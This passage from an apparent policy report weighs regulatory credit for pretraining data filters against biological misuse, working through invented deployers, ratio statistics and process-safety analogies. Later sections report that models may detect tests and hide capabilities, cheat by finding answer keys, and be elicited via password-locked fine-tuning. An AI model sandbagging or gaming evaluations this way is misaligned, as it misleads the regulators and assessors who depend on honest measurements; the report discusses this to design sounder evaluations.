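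A regulator could set an absolute limit, such as allowing a product to complete no more than 5% of the tasks. This needs no comparison model and is closer to what the public cares about. Clymer and colleagues take this approach when they ask a developer to show that expected harm stays below a fixed threshold. But a small, weak model could pass without any filter, so passing is no evidence that the upstream safeguard had any effect. The number is also hard to justify. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power. Some companies do set thresholds on test scores, as xAI does with public benchmarks, but a score does not measure risk until someone works out how the two are related.

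| Comparison | What it measures | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin, lent under security | The filter's effect in this product | The developer controls the twin; few twins exist |
| Similar public model | The filter's effect mixed with every other difference | Can be far too high or too low, depending on the model chosen |
| None, with an absolute limit | How much the product can do | Does not show whether the filter made any difference |

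An assessor with a twin can also report the absolute success rate without extra testing, because the same tasks produce both numbers. Suppose the developer in the invented case did train a twin and lends it to an assessor the regulator trusts.

### Setting the testers' effort

The number of tasks a product completes in testing depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means bringing out abilities that a finished model has but does not show by default, for example through better instructions, extra tools, or picking the best of several answers. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), the AI Security Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. The institute has since found that raising the usual cap on the computing power AI agents can use during a test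 also changes their measured capability.

The assessor should match the testing effort to the attacker it has already specified. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are on average more competent than the novices they represent, have comparable resources, and have an incentive to succeed, such as payment. They also plot how many requests each tester gets fulfilled over time. These curves are useful for assessing a filter, which may only slow an attacker down. A product that completes no tasks in the first hour but most of them by the twentieth has a weak safeguard, and a one-hour test would miss this.

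In the invented case, the assessor might allow one hour per task on each system. With 200 tasks and two systems, that is 400 hours per deployer, or ten weeks of work for one person.

Both versions of a product get the same tools and the same fine-tuning. Deployer B's assistant searches the same library whether it runs the filtered model or the twin, and the assessor fine-tunes the twin on the same clinical texts that Deployer C used. Testers can word their requests differently for each version. NAAIMES says that all models should always be scored the same way, but that a prompt which works badly on one model reveals little about what that model can do. If the aim is to find the most each version will do, testers should spend equal time looking for the wording that suits each one.

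They must do that searching on different tasks from those used in the final test. The network calls using the same tasks for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. An assessor who wants 200 tasks in the final test would then need about 670 to 1,000 in total, although the network calls these shares a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

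A tester who has solved a task with the twin will find it easier the second time, whichever model they use. Different people should therefore attempt each task on the two versions, and neither they nor the scorers should know which version was used. The scorers also need a definition of success, fixed before testing, that counts what the product contributed and not what the tester already knew.

### The ratio and its interval

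Suppose the filtered system completes *a* of *n* tasks and the comparison system completes *b* of *m*. The measure of the filter's effect is the ratio of the two success rates:

*R* = (*a*/*n*) ÷ (*b*/*m*)

A ratio of 1 means that the filter made no difference, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the filtered system succeeded half as often. Any finite test gives a ratio that is partly luck, so the assessor also reports a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true ratio in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. Ratios can't fall below zero but have no ceiling, which makes their errors lopsided. The usual remedy is to work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose errors are close to symmetrical:

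ln *R* ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*)

Converting the two results back from logarithms gives the lower and upper ends of the interval. The regulator should credit a reduction of only 1 minus the upper end, and nothing if the upper end is 1 or more. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the deployer, who is asking for the credit and can narrow the interval by paying for more tests.

The average reduction is not enough to decide whether to credit filtering. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model, filtering lowered the correlation score for predicting mutations by 0.342 in retroviruses and by 0.294 in flaviviruses, another viral family. But the flavivirus figure rests on only three laboratory datasets, and its interval runs from a loss of 0.614 to a gain of 0.025. Filtering may therefore have had no effect on flaviviruses, yet a rule based on the average would have credited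 it for both families.

### Results for the three deployers

For Deployer A's chatbot, the filtered version completes 50 of 200 tasks and the twin version 120. The ratio is 0.42, and its logarithm is −0.875. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/50 − 1/200 + 1/120 − 1/200), or about 0.135. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is therefore −0.875 + 1.96 × 0.135 = −0.610 on the log scale, which converts back to a ratio of 0.54. Deployer A can claim a reduction of 46%, not the 58% calculated from the raw ratio.

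| Deployer | Filtered version | Twin version | Ratio | 95% interval | Creditable reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chatbot without tools | 50 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.54 | 46% |
| B, assistant with search | 138 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 0.92 | 0.81 to 1.04 | None |
| C, model fine-tuned on clinical texts | 100 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.91 | 9% |

Deployer B's result is unsurprising given the earlier experiments in which filtered models answered well once they had the relevant papers. More testing would hardly help B. If success rates stayed the same over 2,000 tasks, the upper end would fall only to 0.96, giving B a credit of 4%.

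Deployer C's filtered model is clearly better than its twin, but the reduction is small at the low end of the interval. The test can't show whether the clinical texts restored some of the missing knowledge or whether the filter was never very effective on these tasks. To find out, the assessor would also have to test the original pair without C's fine-tuning. A's result can't be used instead because A's chatbot has different instructions.

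Deployer A's credit depends a good deal on the size of the test. With the same success rates on only 40 tasks, 10 successes against 24, A could claim 25%. With 2,000 tasks it could claim 55%. NAAIMES recommends using a power analysis to work out the necessary number of tasks in advance. Otherwise, a deployer could keep adding tasks and stop as soon as the upper end of the interval fell below 1, and it would get credit for a useless filter more often than the 95% confidence level implies.

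The formula also assumes that the 200 results are independent. If the assessor had instead run 40 tasks five times each, the results would be weaker evidence about new requests than results from 200 different tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same task, they would carry about as much information as 67 independent results. A's upper end would rise to 0.66 and its credit would fall to 34%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a wider interval. The regulator needs the wider interval because attackers will not limit themselves to the assessor's list.

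Running the same tasks on both systems can instead narrow the interval, because a task that is easy for one version tends to be easy for the other, and a formula can take account of this. In the extreme case, where the twin completed every task that the filtered version completed, A's upper end would be 0.51 and B's would be 0.96, enough to give B a credit of 4% instead of none. Either formula is defensible, so the regulator has to specify one before anyone sees the results.

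The method works poorly when successes are rare. If a filtered product completed 2 of 200 tasks and its twin 4, the ratio would be 0.5 but the upper end of the interval would be 2.7, so a product that is almost useless to an attacker would earn no credit. If either product has no successes, the formula divides by zero, and the assessor has to use a standard correction, such as adding half a success to each count. An absolute limit on the success rate suits such products better. If a product completes none of 200 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1.5%.

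The ratio also doesn't measure whether a product is safe. Deployer A received the largest credit, but its chatbot still completed a quarter of the tasks. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 31%. A regulator with a 5% limit would reject all three products.

### How a careful calculation can still mislead

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, including that the proxy tasks are valid and that the testers brought out what the model can do. It says many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, and proposes halting development when they aren't. Refusing to credit a safeguard is a much milder response that a regulator could adopt immediately.

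Multiple-choice questions are the easiest tests to game. In *Deep Ignorance*, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Points that both versions earn by guessing also push the ratio of their scores towards 1. Even on the paper's stricter questions, the filtered model scored 35.3% and the unfiltered one 43.0%, a ratio of 0.82. Subtracting from each score the 25 points that random guessing would earn lowers the ratio to 0.57. Without this correction, an honest deployer would receive too little credit.

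The format can also change whether an attack appears to work. When the same researchers interfered with the models' internal processing, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but the attack did not succeed when they scored each answer separately. They suspected that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Tasks with open answers avoid most of this problem, but someone has to judge the answers. NAAIMES allows another language model to do the judging if the assessor checks a representative sample against human judgements. If the judge wrongly passed one in ten of the failed attempts in A's test, the counts would become 65 and 128, and A's credit would drop from 46% to 36%.

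Weak testing can make a filter look either less or more effective than it is. If testers lack the skill to get the unfiltered twin to use its knowledge, the twin's score falls and the filter looks less effective. If they never paste a document into the chat window, or ignore a tool that a real attacker would use, they miss ways the filtered model can regain the missing knowledge, and the filter looks more effective. Under an absolute limit, by contrast, any weakness in the testing makes the product look safer.

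Task success is only an indirect measure of harm. *Deep Ignorance* uses a biology benchmark that tests factual knowledge, and it notes that real capability may also require working with images and using tools. The effect of filtering can also look larger or smaller when measured by harm instead of task success. Suppose A's filtered chatbot has a 25% chance of giving useful help on each independent try, and the twin version has a 60% chance. An attacker who needs one success and can try ten times will get it 94% of the time from the filtered chatbot and almost always from the twin, so the 58% reduction shrinks to 6%. If the attacker instead needs three different successes and has one try at each, the chances are 1.6% and 21.6%, a reduction of 93%. To choose between these figures, the regulator needs a view of how the attack would unfold.

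Clymer and colleagues try to supply that view with what they call an uplift model. It estimates how long a novice would need to cause harm without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one, and combines these times with a guess at how long novices are willing to persist. The output is the risk that the product adds to what already exists. For Deployer A this could be very little, because an attacker can download the original model instead of using the furniture shop's chatbot. Unlike the ratio of successes, though, the method depends on surveys of experts.

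Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in tests. A model that hides a capability during testing looks like a model whose developer filtered its data well. Its written reasoning might mention that it suspects a test, but NAAIMES cautions that the absence of such a mention does not rule out the suspicion. If the filtered model hid a capability and its unfiltered twin did not, the comparison would overstate the filter's effect.

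Fine-tuning can help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained language models to show certain abilities only after receiving a password, then tested ways to bring the abilities out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. An assessor could give both versions the same brief fine-tuning on a few examples from the target domain. A model with hidden knowledge should improve quickly, while one that never learned the subject should need far more examples. The assessor has to use few examples to avoid teaching the model the subject.

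Cheating distorts the ratio too. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might search online for a benchmark's answers or find a solution file left in the test environment. If the twin did this more often than the filtered model, its extra successes would inflate the filter's apparent effect. Deployer B's product is meant to find relevant papers in the library, so the assessor has to distinguish that from finding the answer key. The surest way to do so is to read the transcripts of successful attempts.

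For Deployer A, the assessor can make the test hard to recognise by mixing the tasks into ordinary customer chats, with the same spelling mistakes and questions about late sofa deliveries.

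## Deciding whether to give credit, and how much

Based on its tests, the assessor credited the filter with a 46% reduction in successful misuse tasks for Deployer A's chatbot, no reduction for Deployer B's research assistant and a 9% reduction for Deployer C's hospital model. The regulator still has to decide whether to ease any duties, and which ones. It could accept all three figures and still refuse credit because it expects credit to make deployers careless. It could also favour credit in general but find 9% too small to justify easing any duty.

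### Reasons to give credit

Filtering can lose a developer customers, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The computing is cheap, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that limiting a model's capabilities can hinder commercial objectives. For example, a model that knows little virology is harder to sell to a vaccine company. Credit gives the developer something in return, because deployers will prefer a filtered model if it comes with lighter duties. The comparison in the invented case took 400 hours of testers' time per deployer, or $40,000 at $100 an hour. A rule that halved this work for 1,000 deployers would save them $20 million, about forty times the price of the computing contract for all the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance*.

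Some credit for data filtering would reward work that developers do anyway. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, and several thought companies already curate their data to improve performance. Removing duplicates and spam improves a model but doesn't filter out dangerous information about pathogens, so a regulator should credit data filtering only for its measured effect in the target domain.

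Credit can also prevent duplicated work. Without it, every deployer running the same unchanged weights would test the same knowledge, and only the developer can have an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar way to avoid repeated work when firms modify a model. The original developer would write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe, and a modifying firm might meet its own duty by showing that its version stays within the bounds of that case. They worry that heavier duties on these firms would drive out start-ups and leave safety work to people without the expertise to do it well.

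Credit for filtering rewards deployers for choosing a safer model. Supporters can add that deployers cannot do the filtering themselves, but on its own this is a weak argument, because it does not make the product any safer. The case for credit is stronger for open-weight models, because whoever downloads one can leave out the other safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse methods that try to remove knowledge after pretraining.

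The experts in the 2024 survey were lukewarm about filtering pretraining data. Uuk and colleagues' eight priority measures include using classifiers to filter a deployed model's inputs and outputs, but not data curation. Between 51% and 84% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that input and output filtering would reduce risk. Several thought data curation could help against biological and similar weapons, but some warned that a model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from harmless data. One expected curation to work better for models of the next two years, which have now passed, than for later ones.

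The survey collected these opinions before the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. A quarter of the people invited responded, and only 8% of the respondents worked in industry. Respondents also had to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and competently supervised, which is a generous assumption for a filter that few outsiders can inspect.

### Objections to credit

A deployer that hears its model is "filtered" may spend less on its classifier or stop reading its logs, even if the regulator never allowed it to. Engineers have seen this happen with other safeguards. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, warns analysts to look for operators who have come to rely on a software aid to tell them when to act. An analyst who misses this will overstate how reliable the operator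 is. The regulator can reduce the danger by choosing forms of credit that leave working controls in place, such as a smaller fine after an incident. A deployer could still become careless, so the regulator has to keep testing the whole product.

Credit may also make it unclear who is responsible for harm. If Deployer A's chatbot helped someone make a toxin, A could blame the developer's filter, and the developer could blame A for making the model public in a chatbot. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a similar problem with automated methods for aligning models, which can make it unclear who is liable when safety work fails. The regulator can respond by dividing responsibility. The developer answers for what it removed and what it measured, and the deployer answers for its own changes and for using the model only in conditions where the measured effect holds. This works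 less well for open weights, where A may have no agreement with the developer except a licence that disclaims liability. Such a deployer should get credit only if it accepts responsibility for the developer's claims about the filter.

Yew and Judge argue more broadly that companies use protective technologies to influence regulation. Their examples include encryption, synthetic data, open release, model evaluations and alignment techniques. Their claim is that companies can present these technologies as reasons for lighter or voluntary rules, not that the technologies fail. They compare the industry-backed evaluation system to credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

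A data filter could serve the same purpose. A developer might delete a few thousand documents with alarming titles and advertise a safer model, and its customers might then ask for lighter duties. The problem may already exist in biology. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* concludes that current filtering practices "may not be particularly effective".

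If regulators credit only measured effect, a cosmetic filter would get no credit, because the filtered product and its unfiltered twin would score about the same. This depends on the regulator's assessor choosing the tasks and checking the twin. It does not fully answer Yew and Judge's objection, because staff who spend their time calculating the effect of filters have less time for harms that no filter addresses.

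Medical and biological users have a different complaint, that filtering can remove knowledge they need. A doctor using Deployer C's software might ask about a rare infection, and the filter may have removed a document that would have helped with the diagnosis. Credit makes this worse because the filtered model becomes cheaper to deploy than an unfiltered one. A hospital could restore the missing knowledge through a database open only to vetted staff, but its product would then resemble Deployer B's and keep little of the filter's protection. A product can therefore seldom offer full knowledge of the filtered subject and still receive the credit.

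The regulator should never make filtering a condition of approval. A hospital product built on an unfiltered model should also be approved if it meets the same safety limit through identity checks and monitoring.

### When an unfiltered model is free to download

An attacker who finds Deployer A's chatbot unhelpful can try another model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. An unfiltered model of similar ability will therefore often be available, unless the filtered model is among the most capable.

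Suppose that 80% of the people who might misuse A's chatbot can find and run an equally capable unfiltered model, and would do so if the chatbot failed them. The filter can then prevent harm only from the other 20%, so its 46% reduction in the product becomes a reduction of about 9% in the harm done by the whole group (0.20 × 0.46). No survey supports the 80% figure. Novices are less likely than experts to run a model on their own computers, but some websites let anyone with a browser use open-weight models.

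The same calculation applies to A's output classifier, identity checks, and any other control on the chatbot, since an attacker who switches to another model avoids them all. The availability of unfiltered models is therefore a reason to set lighter duties for every equally capable product, but a poor reason to credit a classifier and refuse credit for a filter that achieves the same reduction. The regulator should account for that availability only once, when deciding how strict the limit should be.

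A related worry is that developers use filtering to justify publishing weights, which adds to the supply of models that nobody can recall. Hanke, Maiwald and colleagues (2025) call filtering the "de facto mitigation of choice" for models trained on genetic sequences. In the University of Oxford press release, Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute described filtering as a tool for balancing safety and innovation in open-source AI. If a developer has already relied on the filter to justify publication, a deployer that asks for credit for it is relying on it a second time.

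This double use is legitimate only if the filter works in both situations. The release decision concerns people who download the weights and train them further, whereas A's application concerns visitors who can only type into a chat window. Evidence that the filter slows down one group is weak evidence that it slows down the other. The regulator should not conclude that A's product is safe just because the developer published the weights, or that publishing them was wise just because A's product tested well.

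### How process-safety engineers credit a safeguard

Fuel depots and chemical plants often have several safeguards against the same accident, and their engineers have to decide how much to rely on each. Many use layers of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often a failure or error that could lead to the accident occurs, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed (its probability of failure on demand).

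Suppose the level gauge on a petrol tank sticks during filling once every ten years. An alarm and the operator who responds to it fail to stop the overflow 1 time in 10, and a separate automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency of an overflow is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm takes its reading from the same gauge, it won't sound when the gauge sticks. The analyst then has to leave the alarm out of the calculation, and the estimate rises to once in 1,000 years.

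To prevent mistakes like this, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* allows credit only for a safeguard that is effective, independent and auditable. An effective safeguard can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another safeguard. A sensor with nothing to shut the valve is only part of a safeguard. An independent safeguard shares no component with another safeguard or with the failure that started the event, although a more detailed analysis can accept "sufficient" independence. An auditable safeguard lets people keep checking its performance. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, an American conference paper (IPL stands for independent protection layer), analysts typically leave the auditability test until someone has to carry out the audit.

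The British guidance also limits how much credit a safeguard can receive. If an automatic protection system does not meet the relevant engineering standard, the analyst can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from it. Credit for the ordinary control system has a fixed limit, even if past data suggest better performance.

Two differences matter when a regulator applies this method to AI. First, nobody knows how often people try to get dangerous help from a furniture chatbot, so the calculation can give only the share of risk that remains compared with an unprotected product, not the number of accidents per year. Second, an attacker, unlike petrol, can look for the faulty safeguard and try again. In tests cited by Bengio and colleagues, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. Any failure probability for an AI safeguard should therefore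 come with a description of the attacker and the number of attempts.

### Applying the three tests to a data filter

A filter resembles the design of the tank more than an alarm, because it does not detect or stop anything when a visitor asks a question. The British guidance leaves out tanks whose overflow arrangement prevents an explosive cloud from forming, though it warns that other hazards remain. Similarly, a filter that completely removed a subject would remove the risk that the model answers from memory. In Deployer A's chatbot, up to 54% of the risk is left, so the filter may reduce it by a factor of only about 1.9, which engineers would call a weak layer.

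The filter's effectiveness also depends on the kind of attack. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from a safety consultancy, points out that a safeguard can qualify for one accident scenario and not for another. The filter helps when a visitor to Deployer A's website asks the model for something it would otherwise have remembered, but it does little when the papers it removed reach the model through the chat window, Deployer B's library or further training of Deployer C's weights.

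In those cases the filter also fails the independence test. In Primatech's example, an operator's mistake starts an accident, so the analyst cannot credit a safeguard that needs the same operator to act. Similarly, a person who starts an attack by giving the model the papers missing from its training data defeats the filter in the same step.

On auditability, the British guidance covers how the safeguard's performance could degrade, what to check and how often, and how to confirm that the checks are rigorous. A filter is easy to audit as long as nobody changes the model's weights, because its effect does not wear out as a sensor does. Deployer A can compute a digital fingerprint of its model file in minutes and show that it matches the file the assessor tested.

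The conditions around the model are harder to audit. The guidance warns against taking too much credit for conditions that may change in normal operation without anyone realising that the analysis no longer holds. For example, the furniture chain might add a search tool for product manuals and later extend it to the whole web, and the staff who do this may never have heard of the filter.

Developers' own figures need similar caution. According to the guidance, manufacturers may test components in idealised conditions, and performance on a real site can be considerably worse. A developer's score for the bare model has the same problem, and it would have greatly overstated the filter's value in Deployer B's product.

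### Combining the filter with a classifier

Deployer A also has an output classifier. Suppose its vendor reports that it misses 10% of harmful answers. The usual argument for several layers of defence is that their failure rates multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". Taking the risk from an unfiltered chatbot without a classifier as 1, the filter and classifier together leave:

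0.54 × 0.10 = 0.054

This assumes that the classifier is as good at catching the filtered model's harmful answers as it is at catching harmful answers in general. If it misses 30% of what the filtered model can still answer, the result is three times higher:

0.54 × 0.30 = 0.162

Whether 30% is plausible depends on how the vendor got its 10%. Suppose the vendor tested the classifier on 100 harmful answers from A's unfiltered twin, and it missed 10. If the filter only removes some of these answers, leaving 54, the classifier would miss at most 10 of the 54, or 18.5%. In that worst case the combined figure would be 0.10, so the filter would add nothing to the classifier's protection. A miss rate of 30% must therefore have another cause. The vendor may have tested easier material, or the filtered model's harmful answers may differ from the twin's. For example, visitors may have supplied some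 of the text themselves, and the model may have replied in words that the classifier does not recognise.

| Assumption about Deployer A's chatbot | Share of the original risk left |
|---|---|
| Filter and classifier fail independently | 0.054 |
| Classifier catches everything the filter would have removed, so the filter adds nothing | 0.10 |
| Classifier misses 30% of what the filtered model can still answer | 0.162 |
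| Only the filter counts | 0.54 |

The last row follows from a strict rule in process safety. When one cause can defeat two safeguards, Primatech says the analyst should credit only one of them, and may conservatively credit the one that fails more often. For A, the conservative choice would mean ignoring the classifier, its better safeguard, which seems too harsh if the assessor can measure how the two work together.

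The assessor can get a first estimate without a new test by running the classifier on the 50 successful answers from the earlier test of the filtered chatbot. If it missed 5, the miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22%. Multiplying the upper ends of both estimates gives 0.54 × 0.22, or about 0.12, more than double the figure that assumes independence. This could still be too low because the testers had no classifier to evade, so a new test with the classifier switched on is better.

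### Why safeguards built on one definition fail together

A filter removes the documents that match its definition of dangerous content. The dangerous knowledge left in the model is largely what that definition does not cover, such as a procedure described in everyday words. A classifier built from the same definition is likely to have the same gaps. It would perform well on obvious virology questions, many of which the filtered model could not have answered anyway, and poorly on the dangerous answers the model can still give.

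*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, separates these shared failures from independent ones. Let *q*cc be the probability that a single cause defeats both safeguards, and let *q*1 and *q*2 be their failure probabilities when that cause is absent. The probability that both fail is then:

*q*cc + (1 − *q*cc) × *q*1 × *q*2

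If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. A common cause that disables both 1 time in 1,000 would make joint failure about eleven times as likely. Improving either safeguard would then help little, because about 90% of the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

Buying the classifier from a different company does not guarantee that it will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested for independent failures in software by having people write separate programs to the same specification. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 different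 models, and again found substantial shared failures. Other work cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

*Deep Ignorance* used a language model to choose the blocklist terms for its data filter and to label some of the documents. If a classifier vendor used a similar model to label its training examples, the filter and the classifier could make the same mistakes, even if neither company had seen the other's work. The regulator should ask the model developer and the classifier vendor what their written definition of the danger is, where their labelled examples came from, and which model labelled them.

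The better remedy is to pair the filter with a safeguard that does not depend on a definition of dangerous biology. Deployer A could restrict its chatbot to furniture, deliveries and returns, and use a program to block answers on any other subject. The program only has to recognise the permitted subjects, so a gap in a list of pathogens would not affect it. Deployer B can't restrict its assistant this way because its customers need biology, but it can check that they belong to a real laboratory. Someone might get past these safeguards too, but probably not for the same reason the filter failed.

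### Matching the credit to the evidence

Regulators should require stronger evidence for credit that would harm the public more if that evidence turned out to be wrong. Reducing a developer's fine therefore requires less evidence than letting the developer switch off a classifier.

| Evidence about the filter | Credit it can support | What the deployer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement | At most a smaller fine, if the deployer had good reason to rely on it | Every test and control |
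| Checked records of the filtering run | As above, and no need to investigate the original training data again | Every test and control |
| The developer's comparison of the bare model with an unfiltered twin | Reuse of those results by deployers that add no training or tools | A test of its own product |
| A comparison of the deployed product with its twin | A stated reduction in assessed risk | All existing controls |
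| A test of the deployed product with its other safeguards running | No need for further controls, or a lower risk class | Every control that was running during the test |

A presumption of compliance requires more evidence than any of these rows, because it covers products that nobody has tested. A deployer that wants to drop an existing control has to pass the test with that control removed.

### What each deployer should receive

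We assume that the regulator allows a product only if it completes less than 5% of the misuse tasks, measured at the upper end of the 95% interval, and that each deployer can add controls until its product passes.

**Deployer A** should get limited credit. Its filtered chatbot completed 25% of the tasks without a classifier, so A still needs the classifier. With a classifier that misses 10%, the chatbot would complete about 2.5%, whereas its unfiltered twin would complete 6% and fail. The filter therefore affects the decision by sparing A another control. A still has to prove this with a large enough test. With five successes in 200 tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval would be about 5.7%, but with 10 in 400 it would fall to about 4.5%.

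If the classifier misses 30% of the harmful answers, the chatbot would complete 7.5% of the tasks and fail despite the filter. A would then have to add the furniture-only restriction, which might be enough on its own for the chatbot to pass. The credit lasts only while A runs the same weights and gives the chatbot no search tool or document collection. A should not get a lower risk class yet, because its result depends heavily on one classifier. If an incident occurs while A is meeting these conditions, an authority could reasonably reduce A's fine.

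A regulator that gives A limited credit may well still decide that a shop's chatbot, which few attackers would choose, needs no biology test at all. Williams and colleagues leave firms that use a model as it is outside the scope of their proposals. The regulator's exemption would rest on the product's limited role, so it would apply equally to a furniture chatbot on an unfiltered model.

**Deployer B** should get no reduction in its duties, because its test found no reliable benefit from the filter. With the filter in place, the assistant still completed 69% of the tasks, and even adding a classifier that misses only 10% of these would leave the rate at about 7%. B would do better to screen its library and check who its customers are. If these measures work, the regulator should credit them as B's own. B can still use the developer's checked records to describe how the model was trained,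 which saves paperwork without lowering its assessed risk. Choosing a filtered model should not earn B a smaller fine.

The regulator needs to make two decisions about **Deployer C**, because it supplies hospital software and also publishes the model's weights. For the software, the regulator can record the 9% reduction, but the model still completed half the tasks. Adding a classifier that misses 10% would leave the completion rate at about 5%, too close to the limit to pass. C has to add controls such as staff log-ins and monitoring, just as it would with an unfiltered model.

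Regulators should give the filter no credit for the published weights, because the test of the hospital software does not cover what people do with the weights after downloading them. It is more useful here to check whether C stayed within the developer's safety case, because that depends only on whether C made the original model more dangerous. C can test this without an otherwise identical unfiltered model, by comparing its version with the filtered model it downloaded.

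Suppose the downloaded model completes 95 of 200 tasks and C's version completes 100. The ratio is 1.05, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 1.29, so the test cannot rule out a 29% increase. The regulator has to decide in advance how large an increase it will tolerate, and C has to run enough tasks to rule out anything larger. If C does so, and the developer has a safety case that covers publication, C can document its own changes and rely on the developer's documents for the rest.

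If C fails, it could instead confine the modified model to a restricted environment, as Williams and colleagues suggest. C could stop publishing new versions and run them on its own servers for hospitals it knows. The regulator could then count C's classifier and log-ins for those versions, but C would still have no control over weights people have already downloaded.

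## Choosing between individual tests, certificates and general rules

Deployers A, B and C each had their own test, but a regulator with a thousand applicants may want a cheaper method. It could have someone certify the filtered model once and let deployers rely on the certificate, or write a rule that gives the same credit to every deployment of a certain kind. Both options save money by running fewer tests, so some products receive credit for an effect that nobody has measured in them.

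### Testing every deployment

The assessor puts every applicant through the same comparison as A, B and C. Each comparison costs $50,000, made up of $40,000 for testers' time and $10,000 for setting up the twin and writing the report. Testing 1,000 deployments would therefore cost $50 million and occupy about 240 full-time testers for a year. If deployers pay, a small shop faces the same bill as a large software company and may give up the credit rather than buy the test.

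Individual tests still produce errors. If the filter had no effect in any of the 1,000 products, about 25 of them would by chance have a 95% interval entirely below 1 and receive some credit. Each such error affects one product, and the public bears the risk. A short test can also give a working filter too little credit, and the deployer bears the consequences.

### Certifying the safeguard once

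A certifier checks the developer's records, compares the filtered model with its unfiltered twin in several typical configurations, and publishes the result with the conditions of use. Each deployer then only has to show that its product meets those conditions.

The earlier figures give a rough total cost. Reading a random sample of 300,000 training documents takes 10,000 hours, or $1 million at $100 an hour. Testing ten configurations at $50,000 each adds $500,000, and running the filter again adds about $11,000. If each of the 1,000 deployers spends $2,000 confirming the conditions, the total is about $3.5 million. But many deployments will not qualify. If 300 of them use retrieval or fine-tuning and need their own tests at $50,000 each, the total rises to $18.5 million.

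These sums exclude the cost of the twin. For a leading model, a full-size twin could cost more than all 1,000 individual tests, so this route suits developers that have already trained one for their own research or can produce one by deleting a confined group of parameters.

With a certificate, a useless filter again has about a 2.5% chance of passing, but if it passes, all 1,000 deployments receive undeserved credit. The certifier should therefore set a stricter standard than an individual assessor would. A 99.9% interval needs about 2.8 times as many tasks as a 95% interval of the same width, which would add roughly $900,000 to the cost of the ten tests. A wrong certificate harms the public, as well as deployers who relied on it in good faith and suddenly have to add controls.

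### Writing a rule for a class of deployments

A class rule can cover products built on different models. The regulator might define a class as "customer-service chatbots with no tools, running an unchanged model whose biology filter an auditor has checked". It then tests members picked at random from a register and sets one credit for the whole class. The regulator has to choose which products to test, because deployers that volunteer are likely to be those expecting a good result.

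If the regulator tests ten sampled deployments in each of three classes, it pays for 30 tests, or $1.5 million. A levy of $1,500 on each of the 1,000 deployers would cover this.

Credit set by class is likely to be wrong when products within a class differ widely or are placed in the wrong class. Deployers near a boundary have a reason to describe their products in ways that earn more credit, for instance by calling a search tool a "help function". A deployer whose product does better than its class may ask for an individual test to get more credit. If many do this, the products left in the class will be weaker, and the credit that the regulator calculated from the original sample will be too generous for them.

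### What a certificate would have to contain

The table shows what a certificate for the developer's model might contain, with invented results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target domain | Knowledge that helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen; excludes chemical weapons and hacking |
| Version | The digital fingerprint of one file of weights, taken after all of the developer's training |
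| Evidence | Checked records for every training stage, a random sample of the filtered data, and a comparison with the twin, with the names of whoever ran and paid for each |
| Measured effect of the filter | In ten configurations without tools, the upper ends of the 95% intervals run from 0.47 to 0.58, so the creditable reduction is 42% |
| Measured result with a named classifier running | At worst, 10 of 400 tasks completed; 95% upper end about 4.5% |
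| Attacker and effort | Novices, one hour per task |
| Conditions of use | Unchanged weights, no search tools or document collection, a limit on the length of visitors' messages, the named classifier on every answer |
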